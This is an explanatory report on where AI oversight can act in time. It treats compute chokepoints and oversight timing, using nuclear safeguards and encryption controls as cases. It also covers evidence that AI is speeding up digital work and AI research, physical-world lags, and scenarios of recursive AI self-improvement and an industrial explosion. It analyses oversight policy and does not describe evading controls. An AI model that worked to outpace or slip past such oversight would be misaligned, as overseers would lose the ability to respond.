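# Where to concentrate AI oversight when digital and physical domains change at different speeds

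## What makes something a chokepoint, and why does speed matter?

AI oversight is the power to see what people are doing with artificial intelligence and to delay it, attach conditions to it or stop it. Governments, AI companies and independent bodies such as auditors all hold some of this power. How much oversight achieves depends a good deal on the activity. A programmer can put a new program online and have people on every continent running copies within minutes. A company that wants to make advanced computer chips has to spend years building a factory and then fill it with machines that very few firms know how to make. An official who needs three months to act would be far too late to stop the program from spreading, but would have plenty of time to intervene before the factory opened.

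The program belongs to the digital domain, where inputs, tests and results are all information, as in software, hacking or online persuasion. The factory belongs to the physical domain, where people have to build, grow, move or test material things. The two domains usually differ in test time, which is how long it takes to try an idea and learn whether it works. That may be seconds for a piece of code and months for a drug. Response time is how long overseers need to notice a harmful development and act on it. Short test times tend to give overseers little warning, because someone who can try a thousand versions in a day may get from the first failure to a working result before any outsider notices.

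A chokepoint is a step that many activities must pass through and that few actors control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is a chokepoint for AI. It reasons that anyone can share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas specialised chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers.

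### Five properties of a usable chokepoint

Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute a good place to intervene: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. They include difficulty of replacement under concentration, but it deserves separate treatment because a product with few makers today can have many next year.

A chokepoint must first be detectable, because overseers can't act on something they don't know about. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, an AI supercomputer held tens of thousands of chips and could draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. Its building could cover several football fields and needed permits and a power supply. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but only the owner can report which models are inside it.

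Excludability means that someone can keep users out. A chip has finite capacity, so one customer's work displaces another's, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. It is much harder to keep people from getting a published research paper, because anyone who has downloaded it can easily pass it on, even if it disappears from the original website.

Regulators also need something they can measure, so that they can set a numerical threshold. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, but they have no comparable measure of a research team's skill. That is one reason talent is a poor target for regulation (civil liberties are another).

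When supply is concentrated, a government has fewer firms to persuade or command. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips in 2024, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By comparison, each item on the international control list for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Concentrated supply gives governments little leverage if customers can switch suppliers. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer whom a government cuts off cannot replace them for some time. But this dependence can weaken, and a control may speed that up by giving excluded countries a reason to build their own supply, as Sastry and colleagues expect of the American restrictions on chip exports.

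They rate compute high on all four properties. Algorithms score low on detectability and excludability. Trained models score low on detectability and quantifiability, and medium on excludability. These ratings are judgements by people arguing for compute controls, not measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute.

### Delay against response time

Even a chokepoint with all five properties only buys time, and somebody has to be able to use the time. Let W be the warning: the time from the first sign that overseers could detect to the harm itself, if nobody slowed anything down. Let D be the extra delay that a control imposes, and R the response time. Oversight can then prevent the harm only if

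D + W > R

Nuclear inspection provides real numbers to apply this to. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

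Suppose that inspectors visit a site every 30 days, so that a diversion just after a visit stays hidden for 30 days, and that governments need another 30 to confirm the finding and act. The response time is 60 days. (The 60 days are invented for the example; the conversion times are the agency's.)

| Material at the start | Conversion time | Against a 60-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 50 to 53 days too late |
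| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 39 to 53 days too late |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | between 30 days too late and 30 days to spare |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 30 to about 300 days to spare |

With highly enriched metal, W is at most 10 days and D is zero, so the overseers respond too late. If a rule limits the country to low-enriched uranium, anyone who wants a weapon must enrich the material further, which brings the total to at least 90 days. The rule therefore adds at least 80 days of delay and gives the overseers a month to spare. If better equipment then cut the three months to six weeks, the same rule with the same inspectors would fail, even though nobody had broken or repealed it, because the activity would be faster than the response.

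The other remedy is to shorten R, the response time, but daily camera reports would only bring it down to 31 days, which is still three weeks too slow for the metal. To respond in time, someone would have to decide in advance what to do and be ready to do it within the week.

The agency's estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has every necessary plant, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts and has finished the rest of the weapon, and they exclude the time for transport and final assembly. Even so, the inspection standard has been looser than the inequality above. The IAEA has defined detection time as the longest time allowed between a diversion and its discovery. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces a rule that this should roughly match the conversion time. An inspector who only just met that standard would raise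 the alarm at about the time the parts were ready, leaving governments little time to act.

Early detection matters partly because it deters. The IAEA aims to discourage diversion of nuclear material through the risk of early discovery, and a government that expects punishment may hold back even if nobody could stop it in time. Deterrence works best on actors who can be identified and located. An anonymous hacker has less to fear, so for harms such actors could cause, it matters more whether the harm can be delayed long enough for someone to respond.

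Response time can also include the time needed to build the control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that usage meters inside AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to get into wide use. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, the meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chip making would let governments insist on such meters, but Ansari estimates that it might erode by 2032 or last until 2036.

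### Nuclear material: a control that mostly held

Nuclear material has most of the five properties. Its radioactivity helps border guards find it, inspectors can weigh and account for it, and enrichment requires large, expensive plants. In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten countries that have ever acquired them, out of dozens with the ability. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal.

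It is hard to tell how much credit the controls deserve, because many governments may never have wanted a bomb and there is only one history to examine. Hatz (2025) notes this problem in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Comparing what happened to ideas and materials within that history is more informative. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, kept its ideas highly secret, but Soviet spies obtained them anyway. In later cases, the physical work still held people back. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a weapon has often not been enough to get one.

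Physical controls had gaps too. North Korea built up its nuclear capacity partly through illegal supply networks. Vermeer judges that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civil nuclear technology, probably accelerated the spread of weapons, even though it also produced much of the later control system. In the 1990s the IAEA had to rethink its methods after undeclared material was found at undeclared sites in countries that had accepted full inspections. Its inspectors had concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and a chokepoint is weaker than it appears if overseers watch only those sites. The reforms led in 1997 to a model agreement with wider powers.

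The nuclear case is a very incomplete guide to AI. Chips give off no radiation, so radiation detectors at borders can't catch smuggled ones. Hatz's review adds that private companies lead AI, whereas states ran the early nuclear programmes, that AI moves faster, and that governments have no shared view of its dangers like the one they formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The nuclear institutions also took decades to build, often after a crisis. The most troublesome difference involves model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who obtains stolen or published weights can skip the costly training stage, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

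### Encryption software: a control that mostly failed

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the late 1970s, American intelligence officials worried that its spread would stop them reading foreign communications. For about two decades, the US government classed encryption products as munitions and reviewed them before export. Products above a certain strength could not be exported unless they qualified for an exemption, for example by reserving a spare key for authorised requests. Americans could use any encryption at home, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, officials hoped to influence the domestic market too, since most companies did not want to pay for two versions.

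Foreign programmers could write encryption software themselves. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms with longer keys than the 56-bit American standard of the time, and the foreign products were on average as good as American ones. The paper also relays the case of Brokat, a German firm that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. It ended up with half of the European market.

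Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey. The total is probably sound because a list of named products is easy to check, but it does not show how many people used the products. An earlier government study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets in 1996.

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got hold of it. D was close to zero for these users, who were the people who most concerned the security agencies. The rules also led some technical standards to include a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, and vulnerabilities connected with that practice were still turning up in 2023, in a radio standard for public safety organisations.

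The government simplified its encryption export rules in January 2000 but kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes review before sale, reporting after export and licences for sales to foreign governments and militaries. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that by 2016 people all over the world could buy encryption products or download them free.

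Software was easy to copy, but Vermeer blames much of this on a breakdown in consensus. The agencies had persuaded academics to accept a limited review of research around 1979, then lost industry's support as online commerce grew and companies needed encryption to protect it. The parallel with AI is only partial. An encryption program ran on an ordinary computer, and the seller handed over the whole product. The developer of a leading AI model needs a huge cluster of chips to train it, and can then keep it on its own servers and refuse customers. Encryption is a closer match for open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and run.

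### Most activities are mixed

Hardly any use of AI is entirely digital or entirely physical. A model is a file, but it needs chips. A design for a molecule is also a file, but somebody has to make the molecule before it can cure or hurt anyone. An overseer most needs to know where the physical step comes in the sequence and how much remains to be done after it.

For AI, the physical step comes early. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, while running one copy afterwards takes far fewer, perhaps a few dozen by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues. A government that controls chips therefore has much more influence before the model file exists than after it has spread. A biological weapon also has a late physical step. A harmful design could reach anyone online, but its user would still have to obtain genetic material and grow the organism, which explains the interest in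 checking orders for custom DNA. A cyberattack may have no late physical step, because attackers who have a capable model and a few machines to run it on then need only information.

An early control, such as one on chips, is blunt because the same chips train models for hospitals and hackers. A later control can be narrower, but it covers only the harms that pass through it. Sastry and colleagues concede that as chips and algorithms improve, control over compute may come to delay people's access to a dangerous capability rather than prevent it. Its value would then depend on how long the delay lasts and how others prepare in the meantime.

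## How much faster is AI changing digital work than physical work?

One of the clearest measurements of how fast AI is changing digital work comes from freelance jobs. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered finished projects, mostly from experienced freelancers, and tested whether AI agents could do the same jobs. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools or machines. They collected 550 projects from the freelancers and had a final set of 240, including video games, product designs, architectural work and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

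Each agent receives the client's brief and the input files. A trained evaluator compares the result with the professional's work and grades it from 1 to 3. A 1 means a reasonable client would reject it. A 2 means the client would accept it and it meets the brief as well as the professional's version does. A 3 means it is also better overall than the professional's version. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that earn a 2 or a 3.

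In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3%. The page also lists 17.9% for the model's predecessor, 21.3% for another Anthropic model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the 13-month rise therefore came with a single release rather than gradually.

The scoring may exaggerate the jump. An agent that gets 90% of every project right scores zero, so a modest improvement on each project can turn many failures into passes. The percentage also counts a $50 job and a $5,000 job equally. The average project cost about $630, three times the median, so a few large projects account for much of the value, and an agent that completes 40% of the projects might earn much less than 40% of the money.

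Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that needs physical labour or dealings with other people, and work whose success takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The index therefore measures only digital work that can be tested quickly. Its steep rise is good evidence about that work, but it doesn't show how fast AI is changing the rest of the economy.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to a normal job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models averaged 65% on the grading rubric in October 2026. In a colleague's earlier, smaller attempt, AI failed every task. Partial credit makes 65% easier to reach than it would be on the Remote Labor Index, but both tests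 suggest that agents can do a large part of computer-based work and still need someone to finish or check much of it.

### AI research as an extreme case

AI has probably changed AI companies more than any other firms. Their staff work on computers, understand the tools, and can often test an idea the same day. Claude models were writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Infobae reported in October that a company filing put the share above 90% for September.

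The amount of code researchers write is a poor measure of their research output, because they also have to choose what to try and interpret the results. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate research output from code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, Kwa's economic models all imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion, and outsiders can't easily check the assumption about quality.

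Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed a more direct measure of research, in which companies track how much of their AI research AI performs. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely on its own, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

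*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the number. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 narrow task types at the bottom. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude models then graded the degree of automation on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI must complete most of a task from general instructions, with people only supervising, to count as leading it.

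The measures rely on Claude to grade Claude. Anthropic calls them prototypes and plans to let independent evaluators check them. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be only a grading error, but the exact figure is unreliable.

As outside reviewers, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

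The estimate is imprecise. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

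Even so, several measurements with different weaknesses point in the same direction. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in November 2026 that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a sign that it already has. Doubling the pace would halve the warning overseers get before any danger that depends on the next gain in capability, while their response time would stay the same unless they acted to shorten it.

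### How long physical projects take

The nearest equivalent for physical work is how long a project takes. John VerWey found in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) that American chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production, and those built in the last decade of that period took 918. The full process takes longer because it starts before construction. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, began building in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement.

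Data centres are quicker to build than the electricity supply they need. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that a data centre takes two to three years to build and a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. Dominion Energy, the utility serving northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centres, said in 2024 that large new sites could wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

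Companies can try to generate their own power, but then they have to wait for equipment instead. S&P Global reported in 2025 that American buyers were waiting as long as seven years for gas turbines. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer that year at 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years. AI is one reason for these waits, since data centres compete with other buyers for the same equipment. So far, AI may have done more to lengthen delivery times in this part of the economy than to shorten them.

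Medicines are slower still. An analysis of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 by the American biotechnology trade association BIO and two data companies found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to approval. On average, they spent 2.3 years in phase 1, which mainly tests safety; 3.6 in phase 2, which tests for signs that the drug works; 3.3 in the larger trials of phase 3; and 1.3 with the regulator.

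### Four causes of delay

These waits have four different causes, and AI affects them differently.

Some of the delay in physical work comes from the physical processes themselves. A trial of a drug for a slow lung disease has to run until the patients who don't receive it get measurably worse. Cells divide at their own rate. A silicon wafer spends roughly three months or more in the factory as machines add and etch one layer after another, so even a company with a finished factory has to wait that long to test a new chip design.

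Construction accounts for more of the delay, because crews have to pour foundations, install equipment and make it all work together. Transport and supply also cause delays. For example, a site may be ready two years before the manufacturer can deliver its transformer. The last cause is permission, which covers building permits, environmental reviews, grid studies and drug approvals.

Two cases suggest that only the first of these is fixed. In 2024 the AI company xAI set up a large data centre in Memphis by moving into an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. It says its first 100,000 chips were running after 122 days. The county did not issue an air permit for turbines until July 2025. xAI had avoided most of the construction, much of the wait for a grid connection and some of the permitting.

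Covid-19 vaccines are the other case. Moderna's scientists settled on a design two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, because the company and the government overlapped stages that normally run in sequence and paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine would work. Trial organisers still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. In both cases, money and urgency removed years of delay that had looked permanent, and AI had little to do with it. A government that relies on such delays for oversight should remember that it or a competitor can remove them too.

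### What AI has shortened so far

AI's clearest gains have come before the physical work begins. Anthropic reports that one of its models scored 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists use general AI models to read the literature, write and code, and now acknowledge them almost as often as specialised tools. Most of this is desk work, although biology is a laboratory science.

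AI shortened the early development of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, but testing it in people still took years. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months, a stage that commonly takes several years. By the time *Nature Medicine* published the phase 2a results in June 2025, the drug had been in human trials for more than three years. The 12-week trial had 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 ml of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. The results were encouraging, but the groups were small and the drug still needed larger trials.

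Suppose the work before human trials takes five years, a round number chosen for illustration, and AI halves it. With the 10.5 years from BIO's analysis included, the total would fall from 15.5 years to 13, a saving of 16%. Even if AI cut the work before trials to nothing, patients would still wait more than ten years.

AI could help more by sending better candidates into trials. Only about 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 in BIO's data were eventually approved. If better design doubled that rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although none would arrive sooner. Early results are mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, where drugs have to show some effect on the disease, 4 of 10 succeeded,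 which is about normal, though ten drugs are too few to show much.

AI has also begun to affect the paperwork. The US Food and Drug Administration started giving its staff AI tools in 2025, and one official said they cut a three-day review task to minutes. The agency saved much more time through a policy decision the same year, when it began offering reviews of one to two months for selected drugs, compared with about ten months for a standard application. In construction and supply, planning software can reduce mistakes and idle time, and robots may eventually do more of the building, but the waits for factories, transformers and turbines show no comparable improvement from AI.

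Physical industries can also grow quickly. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Chip makers achieved this even though a factory takes years to build, partly by devoting more of their existing production to AI chips and partly because each newer chip does more computing. An overseer can learn from a long lead time how far ahead a new plant will be visible, but little about how much the existing plants can produce in the meantime.

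### Digital capability and digital transformation

The average worker's output has not surged, even though agents can now do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in March. Most of that period came before agents could do much useful work, so the latest year's growth looks ordinary.

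Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, which is growth from the previous quarter expressed as an annual rate. This measure varies a lot from quarter to quarter and was 1.4% for the second quarter, so the comparison with a year earlier is a better guide to the trend.

Manufacturing productivity rose 0.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for nonfarm business as a whole, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026). AI's different effects on digital and physical work probably don't explain this gap, which existed before capable agents did. The Productivity Institute calculated that manufacturing productivity grew an average of only 0.3% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, when the wider figure was 2.0%.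 The gap also reversed in the last year of that period, when manufacturing productivity grew faster.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) takes a more hopeful view of the national figures. Businesses have been producing more with roughly the same hours for several quarters, and it suggests that this is an emerging structural shift, with early effects of AI as one possible cause. That may be right, but better use of existing staff would produce the same pattern in these data.

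Part of the explanation is that even a large change in some jobs barely moves a national average. If AI could help with 30% of all paid hours and saved 5% of that time (both numbers are invented), output per hour across the economy would see a one-time rise of about 1.5%. The rise in any single year would be smaller if firms took several years to get there. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, that designers often build them to compare new AI with old AI instead of with people, and that companies sometimes train models for the test.

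Firms also take a long time to change how they work. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) gives the classic example, the electrification of American factories. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in these factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which they often didn't do until the old building wore out.

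A company can install an AI model much more easily than a motor, but it still has to decide who checks the output, who is liable for mistakes and which jobs to redesign. Work may therefore change little at first. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) used Danish records to study 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots ought to affect. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and the chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours. The study covered tools from 2023 and 2024, which could not run a long task by themselves.

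Many people who would benefit from AI agents have not adopted them. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, 81% had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Social scientists analyse data for a living and often control their own working methods, so hospitals and insurers may well adopt agents more slowly.

Software developers have adopted AI faster. The share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show activity by coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic, which sells such an agent. Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Falling prices remove one obstacle to adoption, but adopters still have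 to reorganise.

The slow reform of firms gives governments time to prepare for changes in employment and the wider economy. It offers much less protection against misuse, because a fraudster or hacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, without having to reorganise a company first.

The table therefore separates test time from adoption time, which is how long a successful idea takes to come into wide use. The entries for software and office work are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

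| Activity | Test time | Adoption time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including much AI research | Seconds to days | Days for one user, months for many developers |
| Office work inside firms | Hours to weeks | Several years where jobs need redesigning |
| Advanced chips | Three months or more for each manufacturing run | Months in an existing factory, two to five years if it needs a new one |
| Power supply for data centres | Little to test, since the equipment is mature | About two and a half to eight years, less with improvised supply |
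| New medicines | About nine years of human trials | A further 1.3 years for approval, then uptake by doctors |

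## How long would factories, laboratories and infrastructure lag behind?

Speeding up one part of a project can't save more time than that part used to take. Suppose a new product needs eight years of digital work, such as design and simulation, followed by two years of building and testing. If AI makes the digital work 100 times faster, that work takes about a month, but building and testing still take two years. The whole project then takes 2.08 years instead of 10, making it about 4.8 times faster.

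Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to computers in 1967. If p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 80%, the factor stays below 5 however fast the digital work gets, and making the digital work a hundred times faster speeds up the project only about 1.25 times if p is 20%.

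The formula assumes that the physical work is fixed and can't overlap with the digital work, but neither has to be true. Better designers might need one prototype instead of five, or they might test all five at once. Most disagreement about how long the physical world will lag is about how much AI can shorten the physical work.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts from the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, a research project may be short of something that more intelligence can't supply.

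Amodei lists five such limits. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that nobody could predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and the need for other people's consent restrict what anyone can do. Finally, physics sets limits, for example on how many transistors fit reliably on a chip.

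He expects these limits to hold AI back most at the beginning. Over time, AI could find ways around many of them, for example by developing tests on cells that replace slower tests on live animals. His main evidence comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

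Slow experiments did not cause the 25-year wait for that idea, so Amodei is probably right that better thinking could save a lot of time in early research. It is less clear how often it would, because people remember the missed opportunities that eventually worked, while laboratories also have to test many plausible ideas that fail. Any resulting treatments still have to go through human trials.

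### Three feedback loops with different delays

AI development is partly digital and partly physical. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement.

In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and use AI. The main delay is training a leading model, which takes about three months, though developers can refine an existing model much faster. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but they need many months to produce enough chips to matter. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

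Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in that order. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the software loop has already partly started, although people still supervise the research.

A loop keeps accelerating if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each improvement then comes sooner than the last. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they put the chance of acceleration at about even. They put it at about 80% for chip production, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and will probably learn to build them better. Chip production has the longest delays, but they think it is the most likely to accelerate eventually. These estimates don't account for regulation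 or conflict.

The loops would also favour different countries. Davidson and colleagues think that rapid progress through software alone would most likely happen first in the United States. If progress also required better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the power, and if it required many more factories, China and the Gulf states would have a better chance. A government that controls the building of chip factories gets years of warning only if AI progress depends on new factories, and the software loop can run on chips that companies already have.

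### The case for an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a hypothesised rapid growth in physical production once robots can build factories and more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they call rough. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. Robots would later take over the physical work, including making more robots. Eventually, microscopic machines might build almost anything and copy themselves as fast as small animals breed.

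Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three rough guesses: individual workers become twice as productive, AI makes the average firm as good as today's best firms (a factor of three), and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken the office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10.

That estimate is probably too high. The best firms tend to employ better workers, so the estimate counts some of the same gain twice. Workers also depend on machines, and a perfectly organised crew can't get ten times as much steel out of one furnace.

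The next stage depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if robots did all the work and had unlimited AI to control them.

One method compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value that the factory adds in a year. A $1 billion factory that turned out $1 billion of new equipment every year could reproduce itself in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 and used $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives

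5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought prints both amounts in billions, but they must be in trillions. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses US Bureau of Economic Analysis data in which all private plant and equipment totals about $27 trillion, and manufacturers must own more than a five-thousandth of that. The wrong unit doesn't affect the ratio, since it applies to both amounts. Forethought's summary table also has the fraction upside down.

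Davidson and Hadshar reduce the two years to one or less, because superhuman AI managers might get two to four times as much out of the same equipment. The ratio also ignores the cost of human labour, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. More seriously, the ratio omits everything outside the factory, such as the mines and power stations that supply it.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much, and expert AI control might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

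Five months is too short, because that price assumes the factory already exists and will spread its cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to earn back its cost about ten times faster. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks instead of a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then cut it to a year or less, arguing that AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making a robot.

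The two methods' agreement on about a year is not very reassuring, since both rely on large, loose adjustments. The paper's main text gives a figure on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with a less definite "a few years" for the real world.

Growth could then speed up, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Davidson and Hadshar use a range of one to five doublings for robots, and assume that robots costing half as much will multiply twice as fast.

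Suppose the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. There would be 8 times as many robots after 3 years, 64 times as many after 4.5 years and 512 times as many after 5.25 years. If the first doubling took three years instead, the same milestones would come after 9, 13.5 and almost 16 years. The starting speed matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare, but it is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

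### What input-output tables imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, exists. He also assumes that robots and computers replace the workers but production methods otherwise stay the same.

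Binder uses the American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, might include ore, electricity and machinery. He also uses records of the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict, to within a couple of percentage points, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

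The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In matrix form, the condition is

x = (A + D + gK) x

Here x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D gives the equipment that wears out, and K gives the equipment needed to produce that unit each year. Output has to cover the inputs, replace worn-out equipment and supply the new equipment. The solution gives the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

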